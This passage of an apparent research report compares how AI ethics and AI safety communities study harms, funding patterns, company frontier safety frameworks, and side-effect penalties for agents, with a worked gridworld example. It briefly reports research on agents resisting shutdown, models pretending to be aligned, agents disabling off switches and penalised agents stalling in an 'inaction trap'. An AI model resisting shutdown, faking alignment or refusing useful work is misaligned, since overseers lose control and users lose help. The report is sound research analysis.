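In total, 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. General references to "harmful content" don't count, nor does catastrophic risk on its own, so a paper about preventing an engineered pandemic could be among the 89% of safety papers counted as mentioning no such harm. The figures measure how often abstracts identify a particular group of people and what happens to them, not how much researchers care about human welfare.

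The kinds of evidence differ just as sharply. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence in each abstract, and a paper could use several:

| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores computed automatically | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Studies of people | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Audits of a system | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Systems in real use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
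| Attacks on a model | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 2.2% | 37.6% |

In six years, about 17 safety papers drew on systems that people were using. Around 200 ethics papers did, but that is still less than one in twenty ethics papers. Most ethics papers also rely on automated scores.

Benchmark scores are of limited use for problems whose harm happens outside the model. A benchmark can measure how often a chatbot agrees with a false statement, but researchers have to follow the chatbot's users to find out whether the agreement hurt anyone. Benchmarks are similarly limited when an agent damages a stranger's property or a monitoring system gradually acquires new uses. Studying these problems requires observing people and organisations, often for months, and few papers in either field are based on such observation.

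Strauss and colleagues attribute the shortage of papers on deployed systems to a lack of access. AI companies hold the records of how people use their products, while outside researchers rely on incident reports and small or outdated collections of conversations. Companies also have a reason to withhold detailed logs, which might reveal manipulation or leaks of private data and lead to lawsuits. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because researchers don't need a company's permission to recruit volunteers and watch them use a chatbot, yet studies of people are almost as rare in safety research as studies of deployed systems.

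### The weight of company research

The number of papers on a subject doesn't show how much attention those papers receive. Strauss and colleagues found that the five companies published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the six universities (1,527 compared with 3,578, after dividing credit among authors). But the company papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, while the university papers had 78,858, an average of 22 each. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

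The real imbalance is probably larger, because the data omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

The pattern is the same among the 22 behavioural papers. Companies wrote about six of them but received three-quarters of the citations. Outside researchers tend to build on what companies publish, so when companies drop a subject, it can lose more research than the companies' share of papers would suggest. Strauss and colleagues say this has happened to bias in generative AI, which they report is now studied almost entirely by academics. They also found only four papers in the whole collection on moderation and filtering, although companies use both to control what their products do.

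Citation counts are a reason to treat companies' research priorities as more important than their number of papers implies. But citations measure attention, not quality, and a company's paper may be cited partly because its model is widely used.

### Racial harm and catastrophic risk

Silva and Oduro set out to study harm to Black people. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representing all of humanity. In their view, the AI safety community repeats this when it counts human extinction as a catastrophe but racism only as "bias". They stated in advance what they expected to find and which results would prove them wrong.

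Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as a feature of a dataset, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers in either field that focus on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

Part of this follows from the definitions, because the classifier's instructions sent most work on social bias in language models to ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer measures that they say do not depend on the classification. One is the number of abstracts that describe racial harm in the language of safety, which was only three of the 254. But the model that judged the language had already been given each paper's classification as ethics or safety, so this measure is less independent than they suggest. The evidence from conferences is stronger, because where a paper appeared does not depend on the classifier.

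Racial harm has more than nine times as many papers as surveillance and is an established topic in the ethics community, so it is not neglected in the way surveillance may be. The gap is narrower and concerns harm caused by safety measures. Several papers show that toxic-language filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English. The papers present these findings as ethics research, so a safety researcher designing the next filter may never come across them.

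More surprisingly, papers on the dangers that the safety community is best known for are also rare in this collection. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers whose main topic was control of untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That is 1.3% of the safety papers, and only one of the 28 is mainly about biological risk.

Much of this work appears in places they didn't search. They left out preprints, company reports, workshops and the conference tracks for new datasets and benchmarks, where a test for dangerous capabilities might well be published. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who included preprints from safety laboratories, found 21 papers on designing weapons, 40 on cyberattacks, 34 on agents that resist being shut down and 33 on models that pretend to be aligned. The same collection had only five on sycophancy, so missing preprints can't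 explain that low number.

A small number of papers on dangerous capabilities is also weaker evidence of neglect than a small number on flattery, because AI companies test for dangerous capabilities under their own safety policies, whether or not anyone publishes the results at a conference.

### Deskilling, addiction and sexual deepfakes

The counts suggest other problems that may fall between the communities. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that two of these are the loss of skills that people hand over to AI and addiction to AI systems. They searched the proceedings of the main machine learning and language conferences from 2022 to 2025. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on any threat to users' thinking or mental health. They did not check the results by hand because there were thousands of papers, and they describe the numbers as a guide to general trends.

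Their search found no papers on deskilling, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only nine. Ethics researchers often study over-reliance, but they usually ask whether someone should have trusted a particular answer. Deskilling is about what the person can still do after months of accepting good answers. A trial by Wiles and colleagues, which Chalkidis and Søgaard describe, shows why the difference matters. Nearly 1,000 management consultants took on data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI assistance did the tasks better, which is all a safety test of the assistant would have recorded, but they were worse at answering technical questions about the skills involved.

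The same search found two papers on addiction. One proposed a way for online platforms to suggest breaks to their users, which is relevant to chatbots but not specifically about them. Neither standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis includes addiction to generative AI, and nobody has good data on how common it might be. Zhou and Zhang surveyed 529 members of Chinese online communities and found that emotional attachment to the system predicted addiction better than absorption in using it. They nevertheless advised companies to strengthen the features that led to attachment, as Chalkidis and Søgaard point out. A single survey can't establish whether attachment causes heavy use or the reverse. Work on addiction needs both safety researchers, who could measure which features of a model encourage attachment, and ethics researchers, who could study the people who become attached.

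Sexual deepfakes, fake intimate images of real people, are a weaker candidate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list 12 deepfake papers under ethics and six under safety, but neither list separates sexual images from political fakes or fraud. Ethics researchers can treat the subject as a violation of consent, and safety researchers as misuse of a capable model. Papers are scarce partly because academics lack the datasets to study certain kinds of harmful content, as Chalkidis and Søgaard note, and possessing such datasets is usually a crime when they show child abuse. Neither Chalkidis and Søgaard nor Silva and Oduro searched a computer vision conference, where much of the research on detecting fake images appears, so the low numbers may reflect the choice of conferences more than the amount of work.

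Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers favour harms they can identify in a single output. Anyone can recognise a racial slur or instructions for making a bomb, so a team can collect thousands of examples, label them and publish a detector. Deskilling and addiction develop over many conversations, and each answer may be unobjectionable on its own. They present this explanation as an impression rather than a finding, but it fits the counts. It would also apply to flattery that harms someone over weeks and to surveillance that spreads over years.

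### Work in other fields

Low counts at AI conferences may only mean that the research is published elsewhere. Neither Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nor Silva and Oduro included CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, or any conference devoted to privacy or computer security. They also left out medical journals, an obvious place for a study of patients who became delusional while using a chatbot.

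*Brainrot* itself provides good evidence for this objection. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe eight studies of how AI affects people's skills and learning, none of which appeared at a conference they had searched. Lee and colleagues' survey of more than 300 knowledge workers appeared at CHI. Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that doctors became worse at colonoscopies after regularly working with AI. Others appeared in education journals or as preprints. Researchers do study deskilling, then, even though its count is zero. The studies of addiction came from journals of marketing and of technology and society, but two papers on psychological harm from chatbots did appear at FAccT.

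Strauss and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty because they searched by institution rather than by conference. Their collection would include a chatbot paper from Carnegie Mellon University even if it appeared at CHI. They still found only 22 behavioural papers among more than 9,000. But their keywords were narrow, and their search would have missed the colonoscopy study, whose authors work in hospitals and at other universities.

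The problems with more papers aren't always much better understood. Chalkidis and Søgaard concede that most of the studies in *Brainrot* asked people about themselves at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell whether AI caused a problem or attracted people who already had it. Many covered one narrow group, such as endoscopists or users of a single app, and some tested models that companies have since replaced.

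The objection is also weaker against a claim about the two communities than against a claim about research in general. Doctors can show that their colleagues are losing skills, and psychologists can show that lonely people are becoming attached to chatbots, but neither group decides how a chatbot is trained. The people who do are more likely to read NeurIPS papers than gastroenterology journals. If a finding never reaches them, a well-documented problem can go unaddressed by the field that could fix it.

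## Who pays, and what companies are obliged to test

Most large funders of work on AI support either the ethics community or the safety community. The largest funder of AI safety expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and ten foundations concerned with AI's effects on society have pledged $500 million over five years. The two grant programmes best suited to problems between the communities offered a few million each. AI companies also direct attention to particular dangers by promising to test for them, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

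### Money for AI safety

The clearest recent figures come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August. Its largest safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, nearly equals its total commitments for 2024. These commitments may be spent over several years. A $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI, for instance, covers three years.

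Open Philanthropy has been specific about what it wants to fund. When it invited proposals for technical research in early 2025, it expected to spend about $40 million in five months, mostly on grants between $50,000 and $5 million. Its *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas and describes two scenarios that motivate them. In one, AI agents almost as capable as people develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the other, AI becomes far more capable than people, and the methods that kept earlier systems safe stop working. Applicants could propose other work, but Open Philanthropy gave priority to the listed areas and warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to the scenarios.

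Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. Coefficient Giving now says staff time is the main limit on its work. A proposal that combines machine learning with psychiatry needs an evaluator who understands both, or two evaluators, so it could go unfunded even when there is plenty of money.

Other safety funders have similar aims. Coefficient Giving's governance call, also titled *Request for Proposals*, sought projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds scientific research, sought technical research on the risks of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. It offered grants in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million. On a smaller scale, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund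 Grantees*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients. The fund had invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the testing of AI agents, and synthetic content.

Governments pay for safety research too. Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), allotted £66 million to the UK AI Security Institute for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029–30. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's announcement of the new name, said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that its work would not change, so the announcement may only have described what the institute was already doing, but it still gave researchers who study bias a clear reason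 to apply elsewhere.

### Money for AI ethics

The most visible new funding on the ethics side is Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation announced in 2025 as a five-year, $500 million initiative by ten American foundations. They include Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. Each agreed to fund work in one or more of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The foundations spend the money both through their own programmes and through a shared fund, but MacArthur does not say how it is split between the two. It is also unclear how much of the $500 million they would have spent on similar work anyway.

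The shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that will hold meetings in public libraries about how communities can influence AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* says the call would give priority to organisations led by, and accountable to, the communities closest to AI's effects.

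The grant to Resolution alone is 20 times the $8 million that Humanity AI awarded in this first round, but the two sums buy different things, so they don't show that safety receives 20 times as much support. Safety grants often have to pay for computing and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies. Only part of the Humanity AI money pays for research, and several of its grants go to journalism, art, advocacy or advice to colleges.

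Public research funding makes the comparison harder still. UK Research and Innovation, the main British agency, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government. That is more than six times what the AI Security Institute will receive over the same four years. But the total covers AI research and its uses in general, and it doesn't show how much will go to ethics or safety. If a university pays an AI ethics professor's salary and a research council funds their grant, totals of foundation money don't include that support. Ethics research may therefore have considerably more support than the Humanity AI figures suggest.

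Some money from AI companies also reaches community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* promises $50 million in 2026 to nonprofits that engage with AI to advance their own missions. This could help a charity use AI well, but it is not a programme for studying how AI affects the people the charity serves.

### The two growing pools

The two communities have long disagreed about money. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), written for the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety researcher Krakovna answered the complaint that worry about superintelligence diverts resources from present harms. Krakovna described funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk were interested specifically in advanced AI, Krakovna argued, so their money would probably not have gone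 to research on algorithmic bias otherwise.

Eight years later, this is still broadly right about private donors. Safety funding has grown enormously. Ethics funding has probably grown too, although no earlier total exists to compare with Humanity AI's pledge. Funding for the overlap remains small but is no longer negligible. Coefficient Giving also has a programme on AI and human wellbeing. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the funder expected to allocate $10–30 million to research, policy and other work on the subject, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. Even the upper figure is about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

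The argument works less well for public money, because the two causes do share a government institute's fixed budget. Money the institute spends on work on cyberattacks can't also go to work on discrimination.

According to Krakovna, safety donors did not compete with ethics donors, because they were unlikely to pay for work that would not carry over to advanced systems. But for the same reason, they might turn down a project that would carry over only in part. Krakovna recognised that some subjects, such as interpretability, matter for both present and future systems, and wanted more people to study them. Separate pools of funding help such a subject, however, only if at least one group of donors considers it theirs to fund.

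### A proposal that both sides could decline

Suppose a psychiatrist and a machine learning researcher want to test whether sycophancy harms people who have had psychosis. They plan to recruit patients who already use a chatbot, give half of them the usual version and the other half a version trained to challenge doubtful beliefs, and follow everyone for six months. Clinicians would watch for signs of relapse and withdraw anyone at risk. The trial would connect how the model was trained to what happens to its users.

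A safety funder would ask what the result shows about advanced AI. The researchers could answer that sycophancy is an early case of a model learning to please people instead of helping them, and Open Philanthropy's 21 areas included models that trick human raters into giving them high scores. But a reviewer could reply that a laboratory can study this without patients and for less money, and that the company may have replaced the chatbot by the time the trial ends. A funder with many proposals that directly address the scenarios it worries about could reasonably decline this one.

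A funder like Humanity AI would start with the people affected. Health is not among its five areas, though the researchers might argue that the trial belongs under security, which covers people's safety. They would have to explain why a hospital and a computer science department should receive money meant first for organisations led by affected communities. A group run by people with experience of psychosis would be a stronger applicant, but it probably couldn't train the second chatbot. This funder too could reasonably decline the trial, because communities have good reason to resent research that treats them only as subjects.

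The researchers could improve their chances by splitting the project. They would offer the safety funder a study without patients, measuring how different kinds of training change a model's tendency to agree. The foundations would get a proposal without the experiment, to help patients' groups document their experiences with chatbots. Both projects might be good and win funding, but neither would show whether changing the training protects anyone. This example is invented, and funders seldom publish the proposals they decline, so nobody can say how often this happens.

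### Grants for the space between

Two programmes come closer to paying for this kind of work. The UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants funded research on how AI affects the institutions and infrastructure around it, and both engineers and social scientists could apply. According to the institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, it received more than 300 applications, over 150 reviewers helped cut them to 82, and 20 projects won up to £200,000 each. The grants therefore totalled at most £4 million.

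Several of the winning projects combine ethics and safety concerns. A roboticist and a philosopher at Oxford are working together on how AI should make hard choices. Another team studies the privacy risks of models that can identify where a photograph was taken, and a third looks at AI in wearable devices, which can record people without their consent. Others examine the safety of agents that operate a computer, or how automation affects workers' skills. So two of this report's three main problems, harm by agents and surveillance, received some attention. None of the 20 titles mentions sycophancy, companionship or mental health.

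The projects were due to last about a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes them as still under way and closed to new applicants, and reports no results. The institute later opened a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It focuses the fund on four security challenges but welcomes other proposals on safe and secure AI. A single round of small grants can start a project but doesn't provide regular funding.

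The other programme funds the subject that the UK grants left out. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent research. OpenAI particularly wanted teams that combined technical researchers with mental health experts or people with experience of mental illness, which would have suited the psychosis trial. But the grants were much too small for it. Opportunity Desk (2025), a grant listings site, gives a range of $5,000 to $100,000, and six months of clinical supervision would be hard to pay for with that.

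OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications in less than three weeks. If every grant had been for the full $100,000, it could have funded about one applicant in 50. In January 2026 it announced that it had notified the winners and was looking for ways to expand the programme, but it did not name the recipients or report any findings in the announcement.

An opinion article from UC Riverside (2025) called the programme "grantwashing", arguing that companies give small sums for research that cannot succeed while withholding the information it needs. It noted that the offer came a week after OpenAI's lawyers had denied that the company was to blame for a teenager's suicide. The criticism is strongest for questions that researchers can answer only with OpenAI's records, such as how many users show signs of delusion and what the chatbot says to them. It is weaker for some of the other work OpenAI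 requested, such as collections of slang about mental illness, which outsiders can produce without access to private conversations.

Lack of interest is unlikely to explain the shortage of research on chatbots and mental health, because far more people applied to do the work than the programme could support. Low funding alone would not show whether researchers lack interest, evaluators lack expertise, or each funder expects another to pay, nor would it show which community is responsible. There is no comparable evidence for side effects or surveillance. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of funding by problem, and companies do not report what they spend internally on each one.

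### What companies promise to test for

A company can make sure a problem gets attention without giving anyone a grant. If it commits to testing for a danger before each release, it has to employ people who can design the tests, and outsiders can ask to see the results.

Most such commitments are in frontier safety frameworks, in which companies list the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Silva and Oduro point out that the frameworks, despite their different names and structures, converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, but Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale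 and sends serious cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory results.

Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks decide which tests people build, and that the tests then shape which research can get funded and published. They don't test this claim directly. The AI Safety Fund's topics support it, since they include biosecurity and cybersecurity, which are also standard categories in the frameworks. But conference papers on such dangers are rare by Silva and Oduro's own count. The frameworks seem to have influenced what companies test much more than what academics publish at conferences.

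Official assessments of AI risk have narrowed in the same direction. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and they present their work as complementing that of other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. The 2026 edition still covers manipulation, jobs and human autonomy. This division of labour makes sense as long as the other bodies study the omitted subjects in comparable depth.

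### How persuasion left one framework and entered another

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but the company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. It also left persuasion out of its "research categories", which are for dangers that do not yet meet the five criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

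The change had practical consequences because, under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "high" level of a tracked danger until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The announcement sets no such condition for persuasion.

The five criteria also show why slow harms rarely enter these documents. Encouragement that feeds a delusion over several months is not instantaneous, and a company could argue that treatment can reverse the damage. The same applies to surveillance that spreads over years. Requiring risks to be measurable is sensible, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But this requirement also favours dangers that already have good tests, and companies have less reason to develop tests for the rest.

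Manipulation soon reappeared in other documents. Google DeepMind added it to its own framework in September 2025, citing the danger that people could misuse models to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation alongside the three usual dangers. OpenAI therefore included it in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets out how the company meets the European code and a Californian law on frontier AI.

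| Danger | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| AI that improves itself | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Evading human control | Research categories | Three risk tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, with no risk tiers |

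OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and, unlike for the other three dangers, does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is reasonable because manipulation depends on who is using a model and for what. But the document sets no level of manipulation at which OpenAI would have to act. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. That framework may change again, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version.

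Even a full set of manipulation tests might miss sycophancy. OpenAI's definition refers to the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. Such tests would look for models that can change people's minds. A sycophantic chatbot does harm by agreeing with what someone already believes, even if nobody is running a campaign. If it confirms a user's delusion, a persuasion test could show no change in the user's opinion. Laws on companion chatbots create separate duties, but the frameworks give a company little reason to measure sycophancy.

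OpenAI's framework partly covers harm to third parties. Its definition of loss of control includes acts by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. An agent that empties a stranger's bank account could fall under this. An agent that accidentally deletes a stranger's files would not be committing theft, though it might count as a model that people could not reliably direct. The framework is also meant for severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, so a thousand small accidents with different victims could go unexamined even if the combined loss were very large.

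Surveillance fits the frameworks worst. Their thresholds depend on what a model can do, but surveillance usually spreads because employers, police forces or government agencies decide to use a model for it. A model could stay below every threshold while its customers used it to watch more people each year.

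## Side effects as a technical problem

AI safety researchers took up side effects early. A side effect is a change that an agent causes while pursuing a legitimate task but that the task does not require. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed avoiding harmful side effects first among five AI safety problems. Over the next few years, researchers developed impact measures, penalties that discourage an agent from changing its surroundings more than it needs to. These worked fairly well in simple simulations, but most measure how much an agent changes without accounting for who is affected.

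### From one vase to a general penalty

Amodei and colleagues had in mind agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their office robot knocks over the vase because it is rewarded only for the task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything that could go wrong.

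"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested penalising changes to the environment in general. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unplanned disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. A general penalty might also carry over from one task to another, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote this idea as a formula:

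total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world that the designer uses for comparison, d is the distance from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. They preferred a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the large reward for the omelette justifies the penalty, but the small gain from breaking a vase to take a shortcut across a room doesn't.

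### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This gives the agent a reason to prevent any change, including changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.

Another option is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent doesn't interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase before it falls off the end of a belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent rescues the vase, collects its reward and then undoes the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting.

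In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, a baseline known as stepwise inaction. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. The agent must still simulate what happens next, because some actions, such as putting a vase on the belt, cause no damage until later.

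Stepwise inaction has its own problems, partly because doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it stopped steering, and because its actions are compared with that crash, it isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, added that some offsetting is desirable. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks something over, but stepwise inaction penalises the robot for opening the door and gives it no credit for closing it. They concluded that no existing baseline allowed this kind of offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind.

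### How to measure the change

One way to measure distance is to ask how easily the agent could return to the baseline. However, an agent that has broken one vase can never return, so it pays the maximum penalty and has no reason to spare the next 99. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of its reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)

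N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state x. R(baseline, x) is how easily the agent could get from the baseline to x, on a scale of 0 (impossible) to 1, and R(current, x) is the same for the current state. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only reductions in how easily the agent can reach a state.

Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue them:

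total reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for extra goal i after that action, and λ has the same role as β. The reasoning is that breaking a machine in a factory interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer should have specified. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

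### A worked example

Suppose a robot works in a room of six squares and has to open a parcel:

| Robot starts here | Vase | Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The robot can move up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for opening the parcel. It opens the parcel by entering the parcel's square, and breaks the vase by entering the vase's square. The short route goes through the vase, takes two moves and scores 8 points. The long route along the bottom takes four moves and scores 6, so the robot breaks the vase unless it is penalized for doing so.

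A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase and parcel, which makes 20 possible states. At the start the robot can reach all of them. Once it has either broken the vase or opened the parcel, it can reach only 11, and after doing both it can reach only 6. (For simplicity, R is 1 if the robot can reach a state at all and 0 if it can't.)

With the stepwise baseline, the long route costs (20 − 11) ÷ 20 = 0.45, for opening the parcel. The short route costs 0.45 for the vase and then (11 − 6) ÷ 20 = 0.25 for the parcel, or 0.70 in total. Multiplying by β and subtracting the result from the points gives:

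| β | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | Goes around it |
| 16 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0 | Stays where it is |

At β = 4 the penalty is too low to protect the vase. At β = 16 it is so high that the robot won't open the parcel, because opening it is also an irreversible change. The robot behaves well only if β is between 8 and about 13.3.

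Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer misses it. In this room, a designer who lowered β from 16 to 6 in one step would see the robot go straight from doing nothing to breaking the vase.

### What the experiments found

The first tests used tiny simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced one in which the shortest path to a goal pushes a box into a corner, and the agent can never get it out. Krakovna and colleagues used this world and the sushi and conveyor-belt vase examples, scoring agents from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. In the box world, an agent without a penalty scored 0, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

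The other two worlds tested whether a penalty could make a harmless agent worse. Without a penalty, agents already scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Adding relative reachability with the starting-state baseline made the agent take the diner's food. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the agent put the vase back on the belt. Combining the stepwise inaction baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided both problems.

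These results make the method look slightly better than it is, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each world and kept the one with the best score. That score measured what the designer really wanted, including an unbroken vase. A designer who had such a score outside a simulation could train the agent on it directly.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in five small worlds. The full version behaved correctly in all five, relative reachability in three, and an ordinary agent in two. The extra goals were random, and five were enough in the box world. But when λ was above 1, a simpler version of the agent never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the task and left the agent unable to pursue any other goal, so the penalty was always larger than the reward.

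For Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the next step was a much larger simulation called SafeLife. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes it as a grid of cells that live or die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and any damage to green patterns counted as a side effect. Using a single extra goal generated from random exploration, attainable utility produced these results compared with the same learning method without a penalty:

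| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

This was progress because SafeLife has billions of possible states, while the earlier worlds had dozens. But the benefit varied widely between tasks, and the agent again stopped moving when the penalty was high enough.

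### From grids to language-model agents

Some of this work later moved on to other questions, as in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covers attainable utility as part of research on agents that try to gain power. Other researchers continued to work with small worlds. *Learning to Undo* (2025), for example, describes a method that penalises an agent for actions it is unlikely to be able to reverse.

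The original formulas are hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. Relative reachability compares every possible state with every other, which Krakovna and colleagues said was impractical in any environment more complex than a gridworld. Nobody can list every possible state of a company's email system, or simulate exactly what would have happened if the agent had not sent a message.

Recent work therefore tends to classify actions instead. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can compensate for only at some cost, and those it can't make up for at all. Reading a file would belong to the first group, and cancelling a booking for a fee to the third. The paper argues that a more capable model can't reduce the cost of an irreversible action once it has happened, and that only better tools can, for instance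 by adding a way to cancel. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability, also proposes classes of reversibility for agents' actions. *POLAR* (2026) scores actions from 0 to 1, with 0 for any action that has a side effect outside the system.

Researchers also still use penalties in training. *RLVP* (2026) considers an agent that makes real, irreversible phone calls to a bank to settle a billing dispute. With a penalty alone, the best policy is to do nothing (an "inaction trap"), so the method combines a penalty for forbidden steps with a reward for the right outcome. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents and automatically raise its weight after harmful actions.

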